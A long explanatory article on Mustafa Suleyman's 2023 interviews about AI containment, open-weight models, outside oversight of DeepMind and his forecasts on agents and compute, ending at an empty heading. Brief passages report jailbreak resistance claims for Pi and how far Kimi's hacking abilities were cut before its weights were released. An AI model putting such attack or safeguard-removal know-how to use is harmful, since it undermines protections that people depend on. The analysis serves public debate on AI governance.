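# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 interviews as head of Inflection AI: containment, open source and regulation

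## Where did Suleyman set out his views in 2023, and from what position?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In 2024 he went to Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. In September 2023 he was chief executive of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, and was promoting his new book, *The Coming Wave*. He repeatedly told interviewers that AI would soon give a great many people powers that only states and large organisations used to have, and that society had to find ways to limit AI and, if necessary, stop it, which he called containment. He wanted governments to license the most powerful systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), and he pointed to aviation, where strict licensing has made flying very safe. He saw no real harm in the chatbots of the day but worried about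 models a few generations on, while Inflection was itself training larger models.

### The interviews

Suleyman discussed these subjects with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches pressing global problems and how people can work on them. The feed entry for 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023) gives a date of September 1 and a length of 59 minutes. The Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's long-form interview show, where people sometimes assume he made this case, lists no interview with him in its *Sitemap* (2023), *Sitemap* (2024) or *Sitemap* (2025). The confusion may come from the show's interviews with his two DeepMind co-founders, Shane Legg in 2023 and Demis Hassabis in 2024.

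Wiblin's interview is the best single record of Suleyman's views that year, partly because Wiblin put listeners' objections to him, including the obvious one that he was building the technology he warned about. But the interview lasted only an hour, and Wiblin did not follow up on some answers. When a reader complained about this under the summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reply was that time had been tight.

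Several other conversations from the same weeks add detail. Suleyman gave his fullest account of DeepMind's early years to the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris in *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), published on August 28. In *The Lawfare Podcast* (2023), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, asked him what governments and firms can realistically do about the dangers, and the two discussed only the book's material on AI. On October 12, he spoke to a business audience at an event that the Economic Club of New York (2023) transcribed in full. There he made some of his forecasts that are easiest to check, on the growth of AI models and on how soon they would stop making things up.

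The shorter appearances mostly add one topic each. On GZERO Media (2023), he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer discussed five principles for governing AI from their essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Politico's *This tech exec has a plan to rein in AI* (2023) covered the ten steps he recommends in his book. On WIRED's podcast, Lichfield and Goode asked about his idea of testing an AI by whether it can make a million dollars. The Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023) focused on the idea that containment will sometimes mean refusing certain kinds of progress altogether.

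### From climate talks to DeepMind

Suleyman came to AI from politics and charity work rather than computer science. He told Harris that he left Oxford after two years of philosophy to help start a telephone counselling service for young British Muslims, then worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and at 22 co-founded a conflict resolution consultancy. That work took him to the 2009 Copenhagen climate negotiations, which ended without the agreement he had hoped for. He told the Economic Club of New York that he came away thinking "we need to invent our way out of this problem" because talking would not solve it. That conclusion fits slightly awkwardly with his 2023 calls for international agreements on AI, though he had seen at first hand how such talks fail.

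Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and with Hassabis, the older brother of his best friend. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does well across a wide range of tasks, whereas earlier programs did one thing. In 2014 Google's co-founder Larry Page offered to buy DeepMind. Suleyman recalled to Harris that Page argued Google had already spent about a decade building the resources that a big bet on AGI would need, so DeepMind didn't have to repeat that work. It could use Google's resources and still run as an essentially independent subsidiary. DeepMind had little prospect of earning money from its research at the time, and the founders accepted.

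Suleyman ran the applied side of DeepMind until 2019, when he moved to Google itself and became its vice president for AI products and AI policy. In 2022 he left to start Inflection with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and AI researcher Karén Simonyan. He told Wiblin that he spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to give people outside the company some say over what it built.

### Three attempts at outside oversight

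DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. The two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the deal closed, according to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*. The contract barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create. Suleyman seems to have pushed Google hardest for the board among DeepMind's leaders, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. However, Mallaby interviewed Suleyman for the book, according to the publisher's description in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, so this account may rest partly on Suleyman's own.

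DeepMind's leaders then tried to spin it out of Google as what Suleyman called a "global interest company". He described it to Wiblin as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. The law would have required the company to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions, and its charter would have set an ethics and safety mission for the development of AGI. It could also have spent a large part of its income on scientific and social aims. This plan went further than a board because it would have changed the duties of the people in charge.

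On March 26, 2019, while the plan was still active, Google announced a public body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which lasted nine days. It was to have met four times that year and commented on hard cases such as facial recognition. Suleyman said that he and his colleagues had spent two years setting it up. He acknowledged that its members could not block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them.

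The row was mainly about council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and her remarks about transgender people and immigration. MIT Technology Review also reported objections to Dyan Gibbens, a member whose firm developed autonomous systems for the defence industry; thousands of Google employees had already protested against Google's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, resigned on March 30. Google employees circulated a petition for James's removal on April 1, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* put the number of employees who signed it at nearly 2,500. Google closed the council on April 4.

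Suleyman remembered some of this differently in 2023. He spoke of nine members, but Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists eight. He also recalled that four departures, the last of them James's, made the board untenable. In the note it added on April 4, Google said it was ending the council and mentioned no departures. These slips are small, but I think he made a larger one about who objected. He blamed people on Twitter and campaigns on university campuses, and left out the petition by Google's own staff, whose cooperation any such council would have needed.

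According to Suleyman, the collapse also ended the larger plan. He says Alphabet, Google's parent company, "got cold feet" because an advisory council had caused so much trouble that it didn't want to risk the same with a whole company. When news of the negotiations came out in May 2021, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet over the years, but gave no reason for the outcome, so this explanation rests on Suleyman's word. Alphabet also had a simpler motive, since the plan would have weakened its control over a laboratory it had paid for. Suleyman partly concedes this when he says of outside oversight that "power doesn't want that". He concluded that DeepMind had, in a way, never been independent.

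He drew two lessons from this. The first was that a body representing the public will include people whose views a technology company's staff find offensive, and he told Wiblin that people have to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. He called the end of the council "a complete travesty". The second was that companies will not solve the problem by inviting outsiders in. He had few answers himself, and when asked for a realistic next step, he said, "I'm really stuck."

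Suleyman considered several forms of outside oversight. Academics could test models for dangerous behaviour, or audit their size and abilities, but a doctoral student who learns a laboratory's secrets may well take a job at a competitor two years later. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind nearly every week for years, and Suleyman liked having him there but doubted that the visits amounted to oversight. He preferred hiring the security consultants whom companies already pay to break into their computer systems and find the holes, an idea he had discussed with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. These consultants have a commercial reason to keep secrets, but they can still state in public whether a company meets a standard. He also looked to the state, and said that regulation was how things would really change.

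### Inflection and Pi

When Suleyman spoke to Wiblin, Inflection had about 40 employees, had raised over a billion dollars, and was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. It was a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Suleyman told Axios that the new AI companies had adopted such structures as experiments in governance, and that their leaders were more responsible than those of the older social media firms. But the structure is much weaker than what he had wanted for DeepMind, because it gives no outsider a seat or a veto and leaves the directors to decide how to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' interests.

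Inflection's product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a chatbot for conversation, advice and emotional support. The company meant it to remember past conversations and learn about its user, and in time to become something between a therapist, a friend, a business consultant and an executive assistant. "We're not an AGI company," Suleyman told Wiblin. He stressed that Inflection did not offer its model to other developers to build on, and that it was not working on autonomy (a system's ability to set goals and act on them without human direction) or on recursive self-improvement (its ability to improve its own code or training).

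Suleyman made strong claims for Pi's safety. Inflection had trained it very heavily on human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. He said that none of the known jailbreaks, the tricks by which users talk a chatbot out of its rules, worked on Pi. He offered no test results but invited people to send him any that did work. He also said that Pi did not generate code. A commenter under the 80,000 Hours summary called that "trivial to disprove", so he may have been describing Pi's purpose more than its abilities.

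Suleyman said that Inflection's underlying model beat GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and Anthropic's first Claude on most public benchmarks for its scale, and that much larger models were coming. He also admitted to Wiblin that his position gave him "a total conflict of interest" when he argued for limits on the free release of future models, because such limits would help companies like his that already had the money to build their own. He hoped others would make the argument too.

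### The book and its terms

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, and it came out on September 5, 2023. The wave is AI together with synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that both technologies will spread widely because they are so useful and keep getting cheaper, and that engineers, lawmakers and the public would have to work together to contain them. The book ends with a ten-step programme that ranges from research on technical safety to international treaties.

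A few technical terms recur in the interviews. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time; in autumn 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is the usual measure of a model's scale, and people often express it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. When Suleyman speaks of a model "100x larger", he means one trained with a hundred times the compute, which is not necessarily a hundred times better.

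By "open source" Suleyman means that a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and the company cannot take it back. Meta had done this with Llama 2 in July 2023. "Open weights" is the more precise term, because software developers generally expect open source to include everything they need to rebuild a program, and AI companies often keep their training data private.

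Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, such as getting a chatbot to coach them through making a pathogen. Misalignment is a system pursuing aims that its makers did not intend, whoever is using it. Suleyman told Wiblin that the two dangers are "really fundamentally different", although he usually contrasted misuse with autonomy instead. Autonomy is not the same as misalignment, because a system can act on its own and still do what its makers want. Keeping a model away from malicious users helps prevent misuse, but a misaligned model can still do harm when only the company that built it has access.

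## Why did he want AI contained, and future models kept closed?

Suleyman worried about misuse mainly because of how technologies spread. *The Coming Wave* argues roughly as follows:

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and they nearly always spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology will give small groups powers that only states have had.
3. Governments, scientists and companies have such strong reasons to build both that nobody will simply stop.
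4. If these technologies spread without control, somebody may well cause a catastrophe with them.
5. Total control could prevent that, but only through a surveillance state, which would be a disaster of another kind.

He concluded that containment has to avoid both disasters. He told Wiblin that the main danger to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power", meaning the spread of powerful capabilities to more and more people. He was much less worried about the mere existence of larger models.

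### Does technology always spread?

Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, calls the spread of technology a "seemingly immutable law". In the 1440s Europe had only Gutenberg's printing press, but some fifty years later it had about 1,000 presses. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing his automobile, but a century later the world had over two billion internal combustion engines. Software can spread even faster. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (another word for weights) in 2020. Suleyman told Harris that three years later developers were getting broadly the same abilities from models with 2 billion, which were far cheaper to run.

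The law is weaker than it sounds, because a technology that never spread would hardly count as foundational. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. Suleyman calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception" and points to the thousands of warheads still deployed and the long record of near misses. But his argument is about small groups, and no private group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon in eighty years. Cost and scarce materials have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, so his argument about AI depends heavily on whether it faces similar obstacles.

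The book has a useful way of approaching this. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from it, lists nine questions about how hard a technology is to contain:

- Does it have many uses or one?
- Is it moving from physical things towards software?
- How fast are its price and complexity falling?
- Are there safe alternatives?
- Can a small actor do outsized damage with it?
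- Can it work without human oversight?
- Does it give countries a large strategic advantage?
- Does it favour attack or defence?
- Do scarce resources or skills hold it back?

Governments could ban CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because refrigerator makers had cheaper and safer substitutes. Judged by most of these questions, AI is hard to contain. The main exception is the last one, because making advanced chips takes specialised machines and knowledge that few companies have.

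*AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book by Mitcham and Fuchs, lists four of the features that worry Suleyman most. AI is "omni-use", so a rule written for one use misses the others. It is "hyperevolving", because developers can test and improve it very quickly. It is becoming more autonomous, and its effects are asymmetric, meaning someone with a laptop or a small laboratory could do damage that once took an army or an industry.

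### Why spread would be dangerous

Suleyman described intelligence to Harris as "almost the definition of power", because it lets people make sense of information, predict what will happen and change the world around them. He told Wiblin that social media had given individuals the reach of a 1990s newspaper without the licences and regulation that most publishers had faced, and he expected AI to spread the ability to get things done in the same way. He told Marketplace (2023) that only about 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, and raised the possibility that 200 million people could do it within a decade.

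This step seems weaker to me than the first. Police forces, armies and security companies get the same tools as criminals and usually have more money to spend on them. Wide access helps small groups against states only where attack is easier than defence. That may well be true of engineered pathogens, but it needs arguing case by case.

The premise about incentives is easier to accept. States want military and economic advantage, scientists want to discover things and companies want profit. Suleyman also used this premise to defend Inflection, telling Wiblin that others would be just as likely to build these models if he stayed out. That may be true of any one company, but if every company acts on this argument, none will hold back.

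The two disasters, in the publisher's description on BookBrowse, are "unprecedented harms on one side, the threat of overbearing surveillance on the other". In a passage of the book reprinted in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman mostly uses "containment" to mean guardrails, though it sometimes means keeping a technology from spreading in the first place. He would seal a technology away only in extreme cases, such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen.

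He admits that containment looks impossible but insists that it "must be possible". The terrible consequences of failure are a reason to attempt containment even at poor odds, but they don't show that it is possible.

### The ten steps and their critics

In the book, Suleyman proposes ten steps towards containment. The first three are an "Apollo program" for research on AI safety and biosafety, audits to check that safety measures work, and export limits or other choke points to slow development. Critics of the technology should help to build it, and companies should combine profit with a social purpose. Governments should build technology themselves, set standards, and negotiate agreements like the nuclear treaties. The eighth and ninth steps are a culture of caution among scientists and engineers and public movements that press for containment, and the tenth is to make the other nine work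 together.

Mitcham and Fuchs find "something deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of these proposals. Their main example is the Apollo programme. They draw on the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not lift its own people out of poverty. The moon landing was hard, but everyone knew what success would look like. An international AI safety programme would be a "wicked problem", planners' term for a problem where people disagree even about what would count as a solution. The reviewers also doubt that any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects around the world.

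I think this is a bigger problem for the treaties than for the research. A laboratory can get better at testing models for dangerous abilities without a world agreement, and more money would probably help. But a treaty requires rivals to give up an advantage each badly wants, and the book's own premise about incentives explains why they would refuse.

Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, makes a related complaint in his review of *The Coming Wave* for Air University. He thinks the book overstates the threat, then undermines its call to action by showing that containment has mostly failed before, as when the Ottoman Empire tried to restrict printing. He calls most of the book's ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable".

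Suleyman answers the charge of naivety by saying that he never promised a complete solution. In his 2024 essay he describes containment as "the first critical step" and says that none of the measures will be easy. He also concedes in the book that there is no "we" who could carry them out, and proposes to build one. This is a fair reply, but it leaves unclear what would count as failure. His argument for delay is stronger. Export controls that hold a technology back for a few years are useful if others use those years to build defences, even if the technology eventually spreads.

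### From containment to closed models

The case against open source is that if the danger lies in powerful capabilities reaching everyone, publishing a model's weights is about the fastest way to bring that about. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least cut off a customer, which the publisher of an open model cannot do. Sebastian Mallaby, the historian of DeepMind, gives an example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026). When attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal data in Mexico, the two companies shut them out.

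Suleyman told Wiblin that he had taken "a lot of heat" for warning of "naive open source – in 20 years' time". He was worried about models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude on", meaning 100 to 10,000 times the training compute, rather than the models of 2023, and he objected to releasing every new generation as a matter of course. His 20-year date doesn't fit very well with his other forecasts. He expected models 1,000 times larger within three years and open models two or three years behind, which would bring the danger in five or six years.

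He saw no material increase in the risk of catastrophe from the release of Llama 2. He thought it was "actually good" that such models were out there, because everyone could see what AI could and couldn't do, and people who cared about safety no longer had to persuade others with theory. Llama 2 was also some way behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gives it a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

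### The objections

**Suleyman stood to gain from keeping future models closed.** He admitted this, and told Wiblin that he understood why open-source developers were angry. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and people without AI companies have made the same argument. Wiblin agreed with him during the interview, and Mallaby now calls for an international agreement to stop the most dangerous models from spreading.

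Openness does have benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Mozilla has long championed open software, so it has a stake in the question. But these are small models for particular jobs, and a limit that applied only to frontier models would not affect them.

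One objection was that open source can't be contained. Someone had compared limiting it to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called this "a very good rebuttal" and "absolutely spot on", and replied only that people needed to have the conversation anyway. He conceded too much, because only a few companies can train a frontier model. Mallaby points out that they need huge clusters of chips, which governments can see and regulate. Suleyman made a similar point to Axios, saying that AI depends on chips and fibre-optic cables and that the internet is "quite a well-policed environment".

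Keeping models closed is difficult because the companies are in different countries. The open model closest to the frontier in December 2026 comes from Beijing, so an American ban would not have stopped it. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. As training gets cheaper, more organisations will be able to reach a given level of ability, so even a treaty would mostly delay open models rather than prevent them.

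**The knowledge is already online.** Suleyman raised this objection himself. Since malicious people can already search the web, he said, what matters is the new risk a model adds, and he thought Llama 2 added almost none. But he also said that a chatbot can act as a coach, telling a would-be weapon maker where to get equipment and what to do when something goes wrong in the laboratory. A web page can't do that, so the objection weakens as models improve and doesn't support a permanent policy of releasing everything.

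**Closed models concentrate power.** I find this the most serious of the four. Suleyman told Wiblin that the misuse of centralised power was "equally bad", although he named proliferation as the primary threat. He told Axios that AI would "turbocharge surveillance" in autocracies, but would also give their opponents more ways to attack them. He said little about how to stop a handful of AI companies, or their governments, from abusing models that nobody else could run. His own attempts to put DeepMind under outside oversight had failed, which gives little reason to trust companies with that control.

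According to Mallaby, the US government told Anthropic in 2026 not to provide its Mythos model to non-Americans, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. A switch meant to stop criminals can also cut off a foreign hospital. Mallaby would give other countries their own switches if they set up a responsible safety institute to operate them. That would spread the power a little, but most of it would stay with the United States and China.

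### How far behind are open models?

Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. That forecast, which runs to 2028, has already proved wrong.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

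These figures may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. But even ten months is less than half of Suleyman's lower figure.

In 2023, Suleyman had good reason to expect a longer lag. According to SemiAnalysis, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. After that, they caught up faster than he had expected. By December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open model that scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out that May.

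The mistake makes his worry more pressing and his remedy harder to carry out. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, governments and security teams may have only months before an open model can do the same things.

### Can companies remove dangerous knowledge before release?

Suleyman also thought companies could remove dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, from a model before releasing it, by leaving the relevant material out of the training data and training the model not to offer such help. He believed these abilities would be hard to restore, though he was "not 100% sure".

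Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good recent test of the first part. Moonshot reduced the model's hacking abilities before publishing its weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

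| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts made the released model fail about twice as many tasks as the uncut version. But they took back fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the new training would have added to Kimi K3's score, so anyone who downloaded the new model got a far better hacking tool than the old one. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that as recently as that July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a government study, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. That study used different tests, so its figures can't be compared directly with Moonshot's.

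Moonshot had a narrower aim: to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. It seems to have succeeded, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. This standard is close to Suleyman's own question about what new risk a release adds. Its weakness is that each company can justify its release by pointing to the previous one, while the general capability of freely available models keeps rising.

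Hacking is probably a harder case than the one Suleyman had in mind. Finding and exploiting a software flaw draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot was trying to make its model better at programming. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Instructions for making a pathogen are easier to separate from what most customers want, so a company might remove them more thoroughly and lose less. However, safeguards may not last once the weights are public.

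## When did he expect capable and dangerous AI, and was he right?

In the summer of 2023, Suleyman thought it plausible that within two years an AI could run an online business and make a large profit. He had also said the world might need to slow AI down once it got close to being dangerous, but probably not for another ten years. Wiblin said he and some listeners found these views hard to reconcile, because running a business takes a very wide range of skills.

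Suleyman replied that he had predicted success only "with minor human oversight". A person would still register the company and manage the bank account, while the AI thought up a product, found a manufacturer, negotiated the price and arranged delivery. He also said that a model can help people with bad intentions long before it is dangerous in itself. He saw misuse as the problem for the next couple of years, and thought autonomous systems that resisted human control would not become a problem for at least ten years.

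He meant "ten years" loosely. He told Wiblin that he could only predict in blocks of time (short, medium and "very far out", which meant 20 years or more) and that ten years was his medium block. He recalled that people at a 2011 conference in Oxford had written down when they expected AGI, and their answers varied hugely. He also gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the next decade. That belief is alarming in the head of an AI company, but it is hard to test because he named no percentage and would have been equally happy with eight years or twelve instead of ten.

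He said the date could come sooner if engineers designed autonomy into models by default, or if models became capable of recursive self-improvement. He thought a chatbot without these abilities would be safe to train even at a hundred times the scale of GPT-4. Larger models had so far been easier to train into precise behaviour, and he dismissed the idea of a model tricking its way out of its box as "anthropomorphism".

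A model that runs a business for months already needs much of what he called autonomy, because it has to choose its tools, set intermediate goals and recover from mistakes without asking anyone. It is hard to see why such a model should take two years and autonomy ten, unless engineers can add the useful kind of independence without the dangerous kind.

Suleyman's emphasis on misuse was also partly tactical. He told Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had for years put off the policymakers he wanted to persuade, while national security officials listened when he talked about malicious users. When Wiblin asked whether misalignment was urgent even if it was ten years away, Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it and said the field needed ten times as many people. So although he spent little time on loss of control in his interviews, this doesn't show that he thought it unlikely.

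### The Modern Turing Test

Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Suleyman thought chatbots had made it obsolete and wanted to measure what an AI can do instead of what it can say. In his Modern Turing Test, an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), the AI has to invent a product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale. Suleyman called an AI that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*.

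A model can't pass the test by memorising answers, but profit depends on luck as well as skill. If a thousand agents each got $100,000, a few might reach $1 million by chance, so a fair version would need many attempts and would have to count the losses. The result also depends on competition. Once one agent can find these opportunities, thousands of copies can look for the same ones, so an AI that could make a tenfold return when such agents were rare might fail to do so once they were common.

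The two years ended in mid-2025. That June, Anthropic published the results of Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job. The task was much easier than Suleyman's, and people helped with more than registering a company and opening a bank account.

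Suleyman has since moved the date. In December 2025 he told the technology podcast Moonshots (2025) that he expected agents to pass the test within two years, by the end of 2027. TeamDay's summary, *Mustafa Suleiman on the Coming Age of AI Agents*, reports that he called the test "within view". Two and a half years after his original forecast, he still put success about two years away. The same month Bloomberg (2025) asked him about Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that clicks and types in a web browser for the user. He called it magical when it worked but said "it doesn't always get it right", so it was not ready to handle the test's $100,000. Microsoft had not yet released it generally.

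He only called the 2023 date plausible, so missing it is not a serious failure. But his newer forecasts about office work show the same optimism. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks done sitting at a computer within 12 to 18 months. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that by December Suleyman expected models to exceed human performance on "many, if not most" such tasks, probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". The December forecast allows more time and is also much easier to meet, because a model can beat people at a task for years before companies hand the task over to it.

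### Autonomy and self-improvement

Suleyman may have been too early about the business test, but he seems to have expected autonomy too late. Wiblin pointed out that many people were already trying to build autonomous agents, and asked what would prevent really useful ones from arriving for ten years. "I don't think we'll have useful examples of that," Suleyman replied, adding that work on such abilities would not necessarily be an existential threat. If he meant the first part literally, he was wrong within about three years. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

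Suleyman could correctly reply that useful agents are not yet the dangerous kind and that his ten years run until 2033, but people in the industry now expect the dangerous kind much sooner. According to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic urged AI laboratories, including its own, in June 2026 to prepare to slow down together in case models start to create the next generation of models. By September, about three years after the interview, an Associated Press report published in Fortune as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) said the prospect of models teaching themselves autonomously appeared "ever closer to reality".

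Suleyman's position has changed even more than his predicted dates. In 2023 he told Wiblin that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence and was avoiding self-improvement. If the time came to step back from self-improvement and autonomy, he said, "then I will. And we should." In November 2025 he became head of a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. He told Axios that "we are also pursuing RSI [recursive self-improvement], and we should" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). He gave the commercial reason that future gains in performance would come from it.

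He had some grounds for changing his mind. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which announced the team, Suleyman (2025) wrote that models which reason before they answer had crossed "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". But if superintelligence is closer than he thought, he had reason to be more cautious about self-improvement, and he became less so. He seems to have changed his mind because of the pressure he described in his book, where every company builds because the others will.

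He still wants limits. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reports that he told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He sounded more worried in 2026. In September he warned that AI could become a rival to humans, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). That warning is quite close to talk he had called a distraction in 2023. In November he said that AI improving AI was a dangerous capability and that it made him "really, really nervous". Abhijith's *Really, really nervous* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not slowed down and was putting AI agents on Windows 11 computers.

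On November 30, 2026, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that companies should in that case stop entirely, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). In one way this is looser than his 2023 position, though it sounds stricter. In 2023 he named two abilities to step back from, and an outsider could in principle check whether a company was working on them. Whether a company can align a model is a matter of judgement, and the judge will usually be the company that wants to build it.

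### How much larger would the models get?

Suleyman's forecasts about computing power are easier to check because he gave numbers. He told Wiblin that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, and that Inflection, "with the compute that we have", would train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months. He thought companies should disclose their computing power so that others could work out what they could train. He said Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running and would have 22,000 by December 2023. He also said it was adding 1,000 to 2,000 chips a month. That rate would have brought it to only about 14,000 by December, so he was presumably counting on a large delivery at the end.

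An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers normally used for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, Inflection's full cluster of 22,000 chips could do 8.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 7.6 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the cluster could have trained a model with just under four times as much compute in 100 days.

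If Inflection had used every chip on a single model for the whole 18 months, it would have reached about 21 times GPT-4's training compute. Less precise arithmetic, which is faster, would at most have doubled that. To reach 100 times, Inflection would have needed more than 100,000 H100s running throughout.

A more charitable reading is that Suleyman meant 100 times the compute of GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had been out for half a year and was plainly the frontier model. He told Wiblin that GPT-4 had taken five times as much compute as GPT-3.5. A hundred times GPT-3.5 is therefore 20 times GPT-4, which is almost exactly what the cluster could have done in 18 months. Wiblin described Inflection's plan as "10x or 100x" GPT-4. The lower figure was realistic, since 22,000 chips could have reached it in about nine months.

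Inflection did not come close to either. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, and Suleyman left for Microsoft the same month. TeamDay says open-source models undermined the company's whole capital base within months of its raising $1.5 billion.

The thousandfold forecast for the whole field implied that a model would be trained with about 2 × 10²⁸ operations by autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

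| Training run | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates it | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 22,000 H100s for 100 days | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 5 |
| 22,000 H100s for 18 months | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| Suleyman's forecast for Inflection, early 2025 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 100 |
| Suleyman's forecast for the field, autumn 2026 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 |

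Suleyman's forecast was too high by a factor of at least 200 for most of Anthropic's models. Other companies may have trained much larger models, so this doesn't establish the size of the largest run of 2026. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude. If Epoch AI has overestimated GPT-4 in the same way, the multiples for the Claude models and for Inflection's cluster should be higher, but an error of two or three times would still leave the forecast too high.

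### Better algorithms instead of more chips

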